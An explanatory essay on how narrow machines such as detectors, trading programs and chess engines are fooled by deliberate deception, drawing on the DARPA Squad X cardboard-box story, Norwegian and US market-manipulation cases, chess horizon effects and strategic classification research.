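# How narrow machines are fooled by deliberate misdirection, and why they misread people

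## What it means to fool a machine on purpose

Fooling a machine on purpose means arranging what it can observe so that it gives the wrong answer the deceiver wants. The most vulnerable machines are narrow systems, which are programs built or trained for one task, with no general knowledge of people or the world. Examples include spam filters, chess engines, and software that detects people in sensor data. Each bases its output on cues, which are observable signs such as a shape, an order of words, or a movement. Someone who learns which cues matter can fake or hide them. Soldiers and conjurers did the same to human observers long before computers existed, and much of the useful vocabulary comes from them.

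A well-known case comes from Squad X, a programme in which the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, tried to give infantry squads sensors and robots that would widen their view of the battlefield. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon policy analyst, describes it in his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). A squad of Marines spent six days walking around in front of a sensor to provide training data for its detection algorithm. On the seventh day, they played a game against it in which any Marine who touched the robot undetected would win. The robot stood in the middle of a traffic circle, according to Business Insider's *Marines fooled a DARPA robot by hiding in a cardboard box* (2023). Eight Marines tried, and the system missed all of them, according to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*. Two somersaulted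 for 300 metres. Two more hid under a cardboard box, giggling audibly. One stripped a fir tree and walked in behind the branches. The press accounts do not describe what the other three did.

This story rests on the recollection of one participant, Phil Root, who told it to Scharre. DARPA's *With Squad X, Dismounted Units Partner with AI to Dominate Battlespace* (2019) confirms that Root managed the programme but does not mention the game. He was well placed to know, and people rarely invent failures of their own programmes, so it seems likely that something close to this happened. DARPA did not deny it either. A spokesperson told Business Insider that the book appeared to refer to "an early prototype test", and that detection in the next experiment "exceeded expectations in a far more challenging environment". No published data support the story or the reply, and nobody has reported how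 often the sensor caught Marines who simply walked up to it on the same ground. Without that comparison, the eight misses out of eight could be due to the tricks alone, or partly to a prototype that was poor at detecting anyone.

The number of press stories doesn't strengthen the evidence, because they all trace back to Scharre. Business Insider's story and HotHardware's *Marines Fooled A DARPA Robot With A Hilarious Metal Gear Solid Trick* were based on pages of his book that Shashank Joshi, defence editor of *The Economist*, had posted on Twitter. Task & Purpose also interviewed Scharre, and PetaPixel's *U.S. Marines Outsmart AI Security Cameras by Hiding in a Cardboard Box* drew on the book and on Task & Purpose. Some details changed between versions. The robot with a sensor became a "security camera" in the Task & Purpose headline, and then a set of cameras being tested by the US Army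 in PetaPixel's story.

A more important discrepancy is over who explained the result. The usual explanation is that the system had learned to detect humans walking and had never been shown humans somersaulting or hiding in boxes. Business Insider attributes this sentence to Scharre, while PetaPixel attributes it to Root. It would carry more weight as a diagnosis by Root, the programme manager, than as a reasonable inference by Scharre, a writer. Neither outlet mentions a follow-up test to establish which cues the detector used. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result did not indicate what AI could do in 2023, and it is an even poorer guide to detectors now. It is useful as an illustration because the tricks were so simple that one can see exactly where the deception entered.

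### From cue to action

A narrow system that deals with people detects a cue, draws an inference from it and acts on that inference. In the Squad X game the cue was, if the usual explanation is right, the outline and gait of a walking human. The inference was that a person was approaching, and the action was a warning to the squad. The Marines under the box changed the cue, but two men were still crossing the road towards the robot. They didn't need to touch the software or jam the sensor, because every step after the cue could work as its engineers intended and still produce the wrong answer.

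The observer is the party that draws conclusions from cues, and the deceiver is the party that arranges those cues to make the conclusions false. The U.S. Army's field manual on battlefield deception, *FM 90-2*, states that deception requires false indicators for the enemy to collect. The U.S. joint doctrine, *JP 3-13.4*, defines a deception's objective as what the adversary will do or not do because of it, so the false belief that the indicators create is only a means to that end.

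Deception is unreliable against a human commander. Bell and Whaley (1982), in *Cheating and Deception*, warn that an opposing general may accept the illusion and then react in some strange way that ruins the plan. A fixed program is more predictable because the same input will usually produce the same output, so a deception that has worked once can often work again.

Some machines have to predict what a person is about to do as well as detect whether a person is there. No machine can observe a person's intent, the goal they are acting towards, so it has to infer it. The classic way to mislead an observer about intent is the feint, or fakeout, in which someone starts an action they don't intend to complete so that the observer responds to it. *FM 90-2* describes a military version, in which a unit making a supporting attack must supply evidence that its attack is the main one. In American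 football, a quarterback feints by looking left before running right.

A feint differs from a disguise because the cue is real. The quarterback really did look left, so an observer who inspects the look more closely will find nothing wrong with it. The deception lies in what the look leads the observer to expect. No account of the Squad X game mentions a feint, and one would have had little effect on a detector that reports only the presence of people.

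### Hiding the real and showing the false

Bell and Whaley divide deception into hiding what is real and showing what is false. A deceiver can hide something by masking it (blending it into a background), repackaging it as something else, or dazzling an observer who already knows it is there. A deceiver can show something false by mimicking an existing thing, inventing a new one, or decoying the observer with a false alternative. Showing always involves some hiding, because the false display has to cover the truth.

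The reported Squad X tricks all involved hiding. A Marine could instead have shown the sensor something false, such as a dummy with swinging legs pushed up the far side of the traffic circle, so that the squad was warned about the wrong direction. No account describes anyone trying this. Hiding causes a miss, while a decoy causes a false alarm. It is hard to design against both, because making a detector sensitive enough to catch people in boxes tends to make it easier to set off with a dummy.

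In *Macbeth*, an army advances on Dunsinane castle under branches from Birnam Wood, much as the Marine approached the Squad X sensor with a fir tree. Bell and Whaley classify the army's ruse in two ways. The branches mask the soldiers while nobody has noticed them, but once they march, their movement gives the ruse away, and the branches can only confuse Macbeth. The Marine's movement never gave the disguise away to the sensor, which produced no alert at any point in the approach. Distinctions that matter to a human observer also disappear when a machine has only two possible outputs. A sentry might overlook a box, or see it and dismiss it as rubbish, but a detector that reports either "person" or nothing would report nothing in both cases.

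Bell and Whaley also recommend copying no more characteristics than the deception needs. A hat on a stick can draw fire, though it copies only one characteristic of a soldier. The number needed depends on what the observer checks, which is probably the main reason narrow systems are easy to fool. If a system relies on outline and gait, a deceiver only has to disguise those and can giggle without being detected.

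### Error, unfamiliarity and search

Three different failures can look the same in a log of missed detections. Dust, bad light or chance may cause a detector to miss a Marine who walks up normally, which is an ordinary error that every detector sometimes makes. It may also miss a man pushing a wardrobe across the road on a handcart, who isn't trying to deceive anyone but resembles nothing in its training data. Or it may miss a Marine who has picked up a box because he expects it to fool the detector. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) makes a similar distinction between covariate shift, in which the inputs change while the task stays the same, and adversarial shift, in which an agent chooses inputs to cause errors.

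The somersaulting Marines belong under both of the last two headings. As far as anyone knows, somersaults were unfamiliar to the algorithm, and someone chose them deliberately. Unlike most opponents, the Marines knew roughly what was in the algorithm's training data, because they had spent six days supplying it.

Average accuracy is a poor measure of how well a detector resists deliberate deception. Suppose a detector catches 99% of the approaches in a test. That average depends on how often each style of approach appeared in the test, but an opponent can choose which style to use. If one style makes up 1% of the test and always gets past the detector, accuracy can still be 99%, yet an opponent who finds that style will succeed on every attempt. Finding it may not take long. If each new trick has an independent 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one of k tricks works is 1 − 0.99^k,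 or about 63% for 100 tricks and 95% for 300.

Researchers test image classifiers separately against ordinary image damage and deliberate attacks. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019), Hendrycks and Dietterich built a test set with 15 types of damage, such as noise, blur and weather effects, at five levels of severity, to measure a classifier's average performance on damaged images. They distinguished this from adversarial robustness, which is performance under the worst small change that anyone could tailor to that classifier.

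Ordinary errors and deliberate attacks are still connected. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) shows that if a classifier makes any errors on images with random noise, there must be small changes to such noisy images that cause it to fail. On this view, an opponent can use ordinary errors to find attacks. But the connection is loose, and reducing one weakness can worsen another. In the same paper, training classifiers on attacks made them more robust to small changes but significantly worse on images with fog or altered contrast.

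Reporting a machine's worst-case performance instead of its average helps, up to a point. As *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) explains, a properly measured worst-case score sets a minimum for performance across every alteration the test covers. It guarantees nothing about other alterations. A detector could score very well against small changes to its input and still miss a man in a box, because a box is not a small change. Someone has to decide in advance what opponents might do, and opponents may do something else. Robotics research has often left opponents out altogether. *A Survey of Research on Control of Teams of Small Robots* (2016) found that most work on robot patrols took no explicit account of an intruder who watches the robots and devises ways to evade them, and that the few studies that did found the problem significantly harder.

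Scharre uses the usual word, brittleness, for what happened to the Squad X sensor. Here, a system is brittle if it performs well on expected inputs but its performance collapses, instead of declining gradually, on other inputs. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* defines the term more loosely, to include any loss of performance on inputs unlike the training data. The stricter definition is more useful for thinking about deception, because operators get some warning from a gradual decline but not from a collapse. The Marines' game suggests brittleness in this stricter sense but doesn't establish it, since one has to assume that the sensor performed well on walking Marines.

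Operators also have trouble anticipating where a model's competence will collapse, according to findings cited in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025), a paper on how to judge whether military AI is fit for use. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* observes that when an opponent finds that point, a human has to analyse the attack and respond, and the opponent can keep using it in the meantime.

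### What a sentry would have noticed

A human sentry in the traffic circle would have known that cardboard boxes do not walk, and that general knowledge, which a narrow system lacks, would have been enough to make him go and look. He could also have asked why anyone would want to look like a box. People rarely disguise themselves this way unless they have something to hide, so the box should make a sentry more suspicious than an ordinary pedestrian would. But the box hid the walking figure from the detector, which then had nothing to report.

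A machine doesn't need to understand motives to catch the box. A simple motion alarm, triggered by anything large moving towards the robot, would probably have caught it, along with the somersaulters and the fir tree. But the alarm would also have gone off for stray dogs and loose tarpaulins, and DARPA wanted something that could pick out people in a complicated urban setting.

Scharre writes that a human would easily have seen through the tricks. He is very likely right, but no one has reported testing a human sentry the same way. A fair test would be hard to design, because the Marines chose somersaults and boxes to fool an algorithm and would have chosen other tricks against a tired sentry at night.

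People do fall for thin cues. In Bell and Whaley's account, the Germans outside Liège in August 1914 had about 20,000 men in six brigades. The men came from units of five different corps and wore the patches of each. The Belgians concluded from the patches that all five corps, some 150,000 men, were present, and they withdrew an infantry screen as large as the force actually facing them. These experienced officers went from cue to inference to action, just as a fooled detector does. Being fooled once doesn't reliably teach people to resist, either. According to Bell and Whaley, the same trick can work again, often even on the same victim.

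A machine's error rate means little without one for people doing the same job. An earlier DARPA project, RAID, made this comparison for software that predicted an enemy's movements and deceptions in city fighting. *Predicting Enemy's Actions Improves Commander Decision-Making* (2016) describes two experiments from 2005 in which the project team ran wargames against a live opposing force and compared the software's predictions with those of an experienced staff of four. The team reports that the software was at least as accurate and as effective as the staff. This is the project's own assessment of its first phase, so an outside check would be useful. The result also wouldn't carry over to other tasks, because spotting a lie, reading a feint and noticing a man in a box are different skills, and people may be good at one and poor at another.

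## Hand-written rules and the people who learn them

Nobody has established which cues the Squad X sensor learned from its six days of watching Marines. The programmers of a rule-based system know its cues because they wrote them, and the responses to them, by hand. The system holds facts about the current case and a set of rules. Each rule has an "if" part that describes a pattern and a "then" part that gives an action. When the facts match a rule's "if" part, the program carries out the action, such as asking a question, placing an order or adding a new fact. A new fact can complete another rule's pattern, so the program keeps checking until no more rules match or a rule ends the run.

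MYCIN, a program from the 1970s, used rules to advise doctors on bacterial infections. According to *SOME EXPERT SYSTEM NEED COMMON SENSE* (McCarthy, 1984), it tested a rule's pattern against its database, filled in the pattern's variables with whatever matched, and performed the rule's action using those values. A typical rule was roughly that if the organism is rod-shaped, Gram-negative and grows without oxygen, there is evidence that it is *Bacteroides*. MYCIN attached a measure of uncertainty to its diagnoses and could show the doctor its reasoning.

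Rules are easy to check, but a fixed rule is also easy to learn. Someone who cannot see the rule can work it out by changing one fact at a time and watching what the program does. That knowledge stays accurate until a programmer changes the rule.

### Finding the threshold

Suppose a trading program monitors an order book, which is an exchange's list of offers to buy and sell that nobody has yet accepted. The program raises the price it will pay whenever buy orders make up more than 70% of the book, because heavy demand often comes before a price rise. The book holds 1,000 lots (standard trading units) on each side, so buy orders make up 50%. A deceiver who wants to sell places a buy order for 2,000 lots that he doesn't intend to honour. Buy orders now make up 3,000 of the 4,000 lots, or 75%. The program raises its price, and the deceiver sells to it and cancels his buy order.

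A smaller false order would have worked. A false order of x lots lifts the buyers' share to (1,000 + x)/(2,000 + x), which passes 70% once x reaches 1,334. He can find that number without knowing the rule. The program doesn't respond to an order for 1,000 lots but does respond to one for 2,000, so he tries 1,500 and keeps halving the gap. Ten trials locate the threshold to a single lot. A real market would make this slower, since other people's orders change the share while he is testing, and the program may use other cues. Each trial also carries the risk that someone will accept the false order before he cancels it, leaving him with lots he didn't want.

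The program's cue to what people want is the number of lots on order, and a deceiver can supply those.

### Two day traders and a pricing robot

In 2007 two Norwegian day traders, Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby, independently found a similar weakness in a real program. It belonged to Timber Hill, an automated trading firm. As a market maker on the Oslo stock exchange, the program kept offers to buy and sell certain shares open all day to earn the difference between the two prices. According to Information Age, Larsen told a newspaper that the system was "fairly obvious" and said, "After acting against it a few times, you see how it behaves."

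The Supreme Court's judgment, Norges Høyesterett's *HR-2012-00919-A* (2012), gives the fullest account and identifies the men only as A and B. They watched orders and trades in thinly traded shares and noticed that the program moved both its buying and selling prices after every trade, however few shares changed hands. They first bought a relatively large block from it at the undisturbed price. Then they made a series of small purchases, and each time the program withdrew the rest of its offer and raised both prices. Once its buying price was high enough, they sold everything back to it. They also ran the scheme in reverse, selling first, pushing the price down and buying back.

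In an invented example of how the scheme makes a profit, the program offers to buy at 99 kroner and sell at 100, and moves both prices by one krone after each trade. A trader buys 1,000 shares at 100, then 50 each at 101, 102 and 103. He has paid 115,300 kroner for 1,150 shares, and the program will now buy at 103. He sells it 400 shares at 103, 400 at 102 and the last 350 at 101, for a total of 117,350 kroner and a profit of 2,050 before fees. The scheme works because a purchase of 50 shares moves the price as far as a purchase of 1,000. If the program had scaled its response to the size of the trade, pushing the price up would have cost much more.

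The scheme also required the traders to act quickly while no one else was trading. They usually finished within a few minutes, before anyone else could break the pattern, and they sometimes lost money. One faced 42 counts and had made 243,000 kroner before brokerage fees, while the other faced 30 counts and had made 156,442 kroner.

The exchange's surveillance system, a different set of automatic checks, exposed them. It raised alarms on several occasions from December 2007, and on 14 March 2008 the price of one share swung so much that the head of surveillance halted trading. In *Robotsaken*, a presentation on the case to securities firms, Kjøde (2010) reports that the exchange examined well over 100 episodes. The same three member firms took part in all of them, usually accounting for 80 to 90% of the volume.

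In October 2010 Oslo's district court convicted both men of market manipulation. It gave them suspended sentences of 120 and 90 days and confiscated 165,000 and 105,000 kroner. An appeal court acquitted them a year later. The prosecutors appealed, and in May 2012 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal by three votes to two.

The men were acquitted even though all five judges agreed that their conduct fell within the statute's definition of manipulation. The trades were real, but the small purchases served to move Timber Hill's prices and gave the market no true information about demand. The judges disagreed about an unwritten reservation in Norwegian criminal law, under which courts do not punish conduct that a statute's words cover but its makers never meant to forbid. Judge Webster, for the majority, applied it "under tvil", with doubt. She noted that the men gave no false information,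 were small traders, and could do little harm to the wider market. Experts regarded the method as generally accepted. It had even removed an inefficiency, because Timber Hill stopped adjusting its prices after every small trade. She added that a firm might sensibly choose a program with a known flaw if a better one would cost more than the flaw does. She was reluctant to use criminal law to stop other investors from adapting to such a program.

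Judge Tønder, for the minority, replied that the men had created artificial prices solely to profit from them, and that they could have told the financial regulator if they wanted to expose a flaw. He also rejected the comparison with outwitting a poor trader. A person who traded as the robot did would soon notice the losses and stop, but the robot carried on for months because the people responsible for it had not noticed.

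Tønder's comparison seems to describe the machine accurately, whatever one thinks of the verdict. The evidence of deception was in the trading data. According to the court's experts, someone who keeps buying at rising prices without first taking all the cheaper shares on offer has shown that he wants something other than the shares. They thought a rational trader who saw the pattern repeated would understand it, although Webster said this took a trained eye. Timber Hill's program received the same trades but had no rule that compared them.

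AmCham Norway's *Norwegian Day Traders Cleared of Wrongdoing* reports that Norwegian traders had come to see the pair as Robin Hood figures. The prosecutor viewed the outcome less favourably. A month after the judgment, Knudsen (2012) asked in *Robotsaken* whether people were now free to manipulate a market when the other party is a robot. His slides suggest that they were not, because each case would need its own assessment, the majority had been in doubt and new EU rules were on the way.

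### Orders meant for cancellation

Larsen and Veiby paid for the shares that moved the price. A spoofer avoids that expense with a kind of feint, placing orders he intends to cancel, as in the 70% example. The United States made spoofing a crime in 2010. The law's first major test in an appeals court was the case of Michael Coscia, a commodities trader who built software to spoof.

Coscia had watched trading screens for years and noticed that trades were more likely when one side of the market was larger than the other. *USA v. Michael Coscia* (Ripple, 2017), the judgment that upheld his conviction, describes a round of trading in copper futures. Coscia placed an order to sell five contracts at 32755, above the market price. His software then placed large buy orders at 32740, 32745 and 32750, which made demand seem to be rising, and the five contracts sold. The software then reversed the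 process, placing an order to buy five contracts at 32750 and orders to sell 184 at 32770 and 32765. The price fell, he bought the five contracts at 32750, and the software cancelled the large orders. The round took about two-thirds of a second. Coscia repeated the pattern tens of thousands of times over about ten weeks in 2011 and made $1.4 million.

Coscia was aiming at machines. Jeremiah Park, who designed the software, testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy", which Park took to mean provoking "a reaction from the other algorithms". The software cancelled the large orders after a set number of milliseconds, as soon as someone filled part of them, or once the small order had gone through. The firms on the other side were among the most sophisticated in the business. A witness from Citadel said the firm lost $480 in 400 milliseconds, and one from XTX Markets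 put its losses at "probably" low hundreds of thousands of dollars.

Coscia's defence was that anyone could have traded against his orders while they were open. That was true, so the case depended on his intent. The statute defines spoofing as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". Prosecutors inferred his intent from Park's testimony and from a pattern in the orders. On one exchange, 0.5% of Coscia's 24,814 large orders led to trades, compared with about 52% of his 6,782 small orders. His average order was about 16 times the size of his average completed trade, a ratio that ranged from 0.91 to 2.64 for other traders. The jury convicted him, and he received three years in prison.

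A spoofer's orders can make up a large part of an order book. CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), a release from the US derivatives regulator, gives figures for 6 May 2010, the day of the "flash crash" in American share prices. Sarao's program was running sell orders in futures on the S&P 500 index, one of the world's most heavily traded contracts. At times they made up 20 to 29% of all the sell orders in the book. The program changed them more than 81,000 times that day, mostly to keep them a few steps away from the price at which they would trade, and only 81 lots traded. Sarao admitted contributing to the imbalance in the order book, which the court's order describes as one of several causes of the crash.

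Spoofing remains illegal in the United States in 2026 under the same provision. Larsen and Veiby's method would probably not count as spoofing there, since they meant their orders to go through, but other bans on manipulation might apply. In Europe, the Market Abuse Regulation (MAR) has replaced the directive behind the Norwegian case, and Norway now applies it. Finanstilsynet's *Vedtak om overtredelsesgebyr*, a decision by the Norwegian regulator to impose a fine, quotes MAR's article on algorithmic trading. Under that article, placing, changing or cancelling orders is manipulation if it sends false signals or fixes an artificial price and also, for example, makes genuine orders harder to identify. MAR also requires exchanges to run systems that detect suspicious orders, including cancelled ones, and to report them. Whether Larsen and Veiby would be acquitted today is unclear. All five judges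 found that the old wording covered what they did, and MAR's general definition is similar, so the outcome would probably depend on how far a court would still apply the unwritten reservation.

### Chess against a program's habits

Chess programs of the same period also relied on hand-written judgements. Such a program examines its possible moves, the replies to them, the replies to those, and so on to a certain depth. It then scores each resulting position with a formula its programmers wrote, which typically counts a rook as five pawns and a bishop or knight as about three, and adjusts for factors such as space and king safety. It plays the move that leads to the best score it can force.

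If a chess program searches ten half-moves ahead and will lose a knight on the twelfth, its score doesn't include the loss. The result can be worse when the loss falls on the ninth. The program may sacrifice a pawn to delay the loss to the eleventh, beyond the limit of its search, and then lose the knight anyway. Hans Berliner, a chess master and computer scientist, named this the horizon effect in 1973.

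Strong chess players exploited the program's limited search horizon by keeping the position blocked and pursuing slow plans whose benefits lay beyond it. They avoided sharp fights, where the program calculated better than they did. This style was never dependable. Garry Kasparov opened with unusual moves against IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, hoping to take it out of its library of prepared openings, and lost the match. Vladimir Kramnik won two games against Deep Fritz in 2002 by playing patiently. Later in the match he sacrificed a piece for an attack, the kind of play computers handle best, and lost that game. The match ended 4–4.

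In 2008, the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura beat Rybka, then the strongest chess engine, in a game with three minutes a side. Copeland describes the game in *Hikaru Nakamura Crushes Computer In Blitz Chess*. Nakamura drew Rybka into advancing its pawns and gaining space until the pawns were locked together and neither side could get through. He then gave up both his rooks for less valuable pieces. This put Rybka well ahead by its own scoring, even though rooks are almost useless in a position with no open lines.

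In chess, a player may claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. An engine scores a draw as zero, so when its formula shows it winning, it ranks any move with a positive score above a draw, even if the move is bad. As the fifty-move limit approached, Rybka broke the blockade with a pawn move, the only way to avoid the draw. Copeland calls this a serious error. Very short of time, Rybka then missed a chance to set up an impregnable defence, and Nakamura broke through. He promoted most of his pawns to bishops, presumably for fun, and gave checkmate on move 271.

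Nakamura thus exploited the engine's avoidance of a draw. Many engines also have a "contempt" setting, which makes a draw count as worse than an equal position. ChessBase's *The Milov vs Rybka handicap match* shows that Rybka's developers used one, but no account of Nakamura's game gives its value. The setting isn't needed to explain the game, because the captured material inflated the engine's score enough to make a draw look bad.

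Nakamura had already practiced this. *More on computers and humans* (Mackenzie, February 2008) passed on a reader's report that he was sacrificing material against a computer in very fast games, blocking the position and collecting fifty-move draws. The computer was rated 3600 and he was rated about 3300. Under the standard rating formula, a player 300 points behind should score about 15%, so every draw raised his rating. Copeland, who watched such games live, recalls masters finding what worked by trial and error while the engine repeated its mistakes. This is the same kind of probing as the search for the 70% threshold. But the famous game shows only that the method could work. Neither account reports how many games Nakamura lost on the way, and three-minute chess gave Rybka little time to search.

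Today's engines search much deeper and judge positions with trained neural networks, and no human can expect to beat one in an even game by blocking the position. Even some years ago, Nakamura lost to the engine Stockfish despite having help from an older version of Rybka, as *Stockfish Outlasts "Rybkamura"* reports. Trained programs can have weaknesses of their own, as researchers later found in Go.

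### Why more rules leave gaps

The obvious response to any of these tricks is to add a rule, but each new rule gives a deceiver another cue to learn. Timber Hill's program, for example, could have ignored purchases that took only part of its offer. It could also have checked whether the same broker had just bought three times in a row. That check could have made an exception when news had broken about the company, unless the broker was spreading the news.

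McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, had described the general problem in 1984. He called expert systems, programs that capture a specialist's knowledge, usually as rules, brittle because they were hard to extend beyond their original scope and usually did not detect their own limitations. This differs a little from the sudden collapse of performance in detectors, though one can lead to the other. His example was MYCIN, whose rules dealt with bacteria, symptoms and antibiotics but could not represent death. For a patient with cholera bacteria in his intestines, it would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die of cholera long before the course ended. Any doctor would know to treat the diarrhoea as well.

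Adding a rule about cholera would correct MYCIN's advice only on cholera. In *COMMON SENSE KNOWLEDGE*, another part of the same lecture, McCarthy (1984) doubted that such rules could ever hold what everyone knows. His example was the fact that colliding objects often make a noise. A person can use that fact to make a noise, avoid one, explain one, or work out why there was none. A person can also see that an intruder who steps on gravel will set the dog barking. A production rule, the if-then kind that MYCIN used, contains the fact only as one step in one procedure. McCarthy also held that a program that has to compete with people must be able to represent their beliefs, goals and intentions. The accounts of Timber Hill's program do not suggest that it did this.

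McCarthy had earlier named a related difficulty the "qualification problem". One example is the rule that a person can cross a river if there is a boat. The rule fails if the boat leaks, the oars are missing, the river has frozen or the owner objects, and nobody can list every exception. The usual solution is a default, where the program assumes the boat is usable unless it has information to the contrary. McCarthy did much of the early work on this approach.

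Assuming that a boat doesn't leak is a good default when the only risk is accident, because most boats don't. Defaults are much weaker against deceivers, who look for exceptions nobody wrote down and make them happen. In an ordinary market, a program that treats every order as genuine unless it has evidence otherwise will be right nearly all the time. Coscia profited from that default by placing orders he intended to cancel.

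In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) and, with his brother Stuart, in *Mind over Machine* (1986), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that the problem went deeper than missing rules, because skilled people do not work by following rules, even unconsciously. A learner driver changes gear at the speed the instructor has given, while an experienced driver responds to the whole situation and often can't state a rule that would reproduce what he does. An expert asked for his rules tends to recall the ones he learned as a beginner, so a program built from them should perform worse than he does. Dreyfus also argued that someone has to judge when a rule applies, and if that judgement needs another rule, then applying that rule needs yet another, without end.

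The brothers offered an experiment as support. They had Julio Kaplan, an international chess master, add up numbers read out at about one a second while he played a slightly weaker master at five seconds a move. Kaplan more than held his own, which they took as a sign that he was recognising good moves rather than working them out. The test was informal and involved only one player, and it can't rule out that Kaplan was calculating rapidly without being aware of it.

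Even if Dreyfus was right about people, a machine may not need a person's kind of skill. Rybka reached the top of computer chess with a hand-written formula and a great deal of search. MYCIN is also a difficult case for his argument, since McCarthy reports that, when used as intended, it scored better than practising physicians and as well as specialists in bacterial disease. Dreyfus's argument holds up better where no one can say in advance which facts will matter. That is truer of share prices, which can depend on almost anything, including who is trying to move them, than of chess, where the position contains nearly everything relevant to the next move.

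### Rules that work well enough

Many rule-based systems have nevertheless worked well for years. The computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation used one called XCON, which grew to thousands of rules, to check that customers' orders had all the right parts. The company credited it with saving tens of millions of dollars a year. New products kept making old rules wrong, but the company could afford the constant upkeep. XCON also had an advantage over trading programs because customers gained nothing by tricking it into sending the wrong cables, just as doctors gained nothing by tricking MYCIN.

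When someone does gain from exploiting a rule, varying the rule can make that harder. Suppose the program in the trading example draws a new threshold between 65% and 80% at random each minute. The false order for 2,000 lots now works only about two times in three. To be sure of a response, the deceiver has to raise the buyers' share to 80%, which takes 3,000 lots instead of 1,334, and he stands to lose more if someone accepts the order. The variation also has a drawback for the program's owner, because the program will sometimes respond late to real demand. Game theory offers ways to choose how likely each threshold should be.

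Repairs also help more than the qualification problem might suggest, because a patch need not cover every possible exception if it covers the ones that are easiest to exploit. Once Timber Hill stopped moving its prices on every small trade, that particular scheme no longer worked. Rybka's developers considered Rybka 3 much better than earlier versions at handling blocked positions, though they still wanted to improve it further.

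Monitoring can catch some deceptions that the rules miss, because a deception can leave a detectable pattern even if nobody foresaw it. Anyone who compared how often Coscia's large and small orders went through would have noticed the gap, whichever algorithm he was trying to provoke. A spoofer who knows about such a check can let more of his large orders trade, but then he has to bear the losses that cancelling was meant to avoid.

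The alarms in Oslo worked, but people were slow to act on them. Surveillance staff first discussed the pattern in December 2007, and the exchange assigned someone to the case in February 2008. The charges against the two men cover the period up to March. Together they made just under 400,000 kroner before fees. That may well be less than Timber Hill would have spent on a program that nobody could fool.

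## What it costs to fake a signal

A cue stays informative under deception only if a deceiver would lose more by faking it than he would gain. Michael Coscia's spoof orders fooled other trading programs and cost him almost nothing. If the exchange had forced him to leave each order open for a minute, he would have had to risk real money, and his orders would have been better evidence of what he intended to trade.

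Economists call such a cue a costly signal and credit the theory to Michael Spence. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), Spence considered employers who can't tell how productive an applicant will be. In his simplest example, some applicants will produce 1 unit of output and others 2. Education teaches them nothing useful, but each unit of it costs the less productive applicants 1 and the more productive ones only ½. An employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y units of education and 1 to everyone else, so reaching y raises a person's wage by 1. Reaching y costs a less productive applicant y, which isn't worth it if y is more than 1. It costs a more productive applicant y/2, which is worth it if y is less than 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups perfectly.

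Macmillan's textbook chapter *Signaling to Solve Asymmetric Information Problems* explains that, to sort people, a signal must cost some types of sender less than others. If education cost both groups the same, they would have the same reason to buy it, however high the price. Even when the signal does sort people, each productive applicant at y = 1.5 spends 0.75 to prove that they were already productive.

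Spence used the word "index" for an attribute that applicants cannot change at will, such as age. An index would be an ideal cue for a machine that has to resist deception. Much of the appeal of lie detectors comes from the hope that a racing heart is an index.

### A pass mark that people can game

Computer scientists have applied similar reasoning to trained classifiers in a field called strategic classification, which studies what happens when the people being classified spend money or effort to change their features and get a better result. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) begins with the finding that children from homes with many books do well at school. A school could use the number of books to choose its pupils, but parents who knew this could fill an attic with cheap books that nobody reads.

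In one model, a designer publishes a classifier f. A person with true features x sees f and presents the features x′ that maximise f(x′) − c(x, x′), the value of the classification minus the cost of presenting x′ instead of x. The designer anticipates this response and chooses f to classify the true x correctly as often as possible.

Hardt and colleagues score rejection as −1 and acceptance as 1, so faking a pass is worth 2. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) uses 0 and 1, so passing is worth 1, which makes the arithmetic easier. Suppose, on this second scale, that people with a true score of 70 or more deserve to pass a test, and that each faked point costs 0.1. With a pass mark of 70, someone with a true score of 65 can gain 1 at a cost of 0.5. Someone on 60 would break even, and someone on 59 would lose by trying. If people who break even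 go ahead, everyone with a true score of 60 or more passes.

The designer can restore the right cut-off by raising the pass mark to 80, which only people from 70 up can reach. But honest people between 70 and 79, who would have passed a test that nobody gamed, then have to fake points to pass too. The table shows what happens if there is one person at each whole score.

| Pass mark | Unqualified people who pass | Total cost to unqualified people | Total cost to qualified people |
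|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 10 | 5.5 | 0 |
| 75 | 5 | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| 80 | 0 | 0 | 5.5 |

In this example, the wasted effort adds up to 5.5 at every mark. A stricter mark shifts it from the people who don't deserve to pass to the people who do.

How far the mark must be raised depends on the cost of faking a point. At 0.02 a point, it could be worth faking up to 50 points, so the mark would have to be 120, which is useless on a test marked out of 100. At more than 1 a point, nobody would fake anything, and the original mark of 70 would work. Spam filters can benefit from cues that are costly to fake. Hardt and colleagues note that a spammer whose message links to malware could remove the link to look harmless, but the message would no longer serve its purpose.

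Raising the pass mark works less well when faking a point costs some people more than others. A coached applicant who pays 0.05 a point can climb 20 points, from 60 to 80. Someone who pays 0.2 a point can climb only five, so a qualified person on 72 reaches 77 and fails. No single mark can fail the first applicant and pass the second.

Milli and colleagues call the average cost that qualified people must incur to pass the "social burden". They prove that, for a broad class of cost functions, any classifier that is more accurate than the ordinary one once people start gaming also imposes a higher social burden. They advise choosing a mark between the two extremes, like the 75 in the table, depending on how much the burden matters. They also show that the burden can fall more heavily on disadvantaged groups, and that the gap widens as the institution becomes more accurate. Hu and colleagues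 reached a related conclusion about unequal costs, according to *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021).

Creditworthy Americans already bear this burden. Milli and colleagues point out that they routinely open extra credit lines just to improve their scores. The model may understate the harm because it assumes everyone knows the rule and responds perfectly. An honest person with a score of 75 who doesn't realise others are padding their scores, or who refuses to do the same, fails.

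Some responses to a rule are welcome. A pupil who prepares for an exam by studying ends up knowing more, so the higher score is accurate. The attic full of books is a problem because it changes the cue without changing the child's ability.

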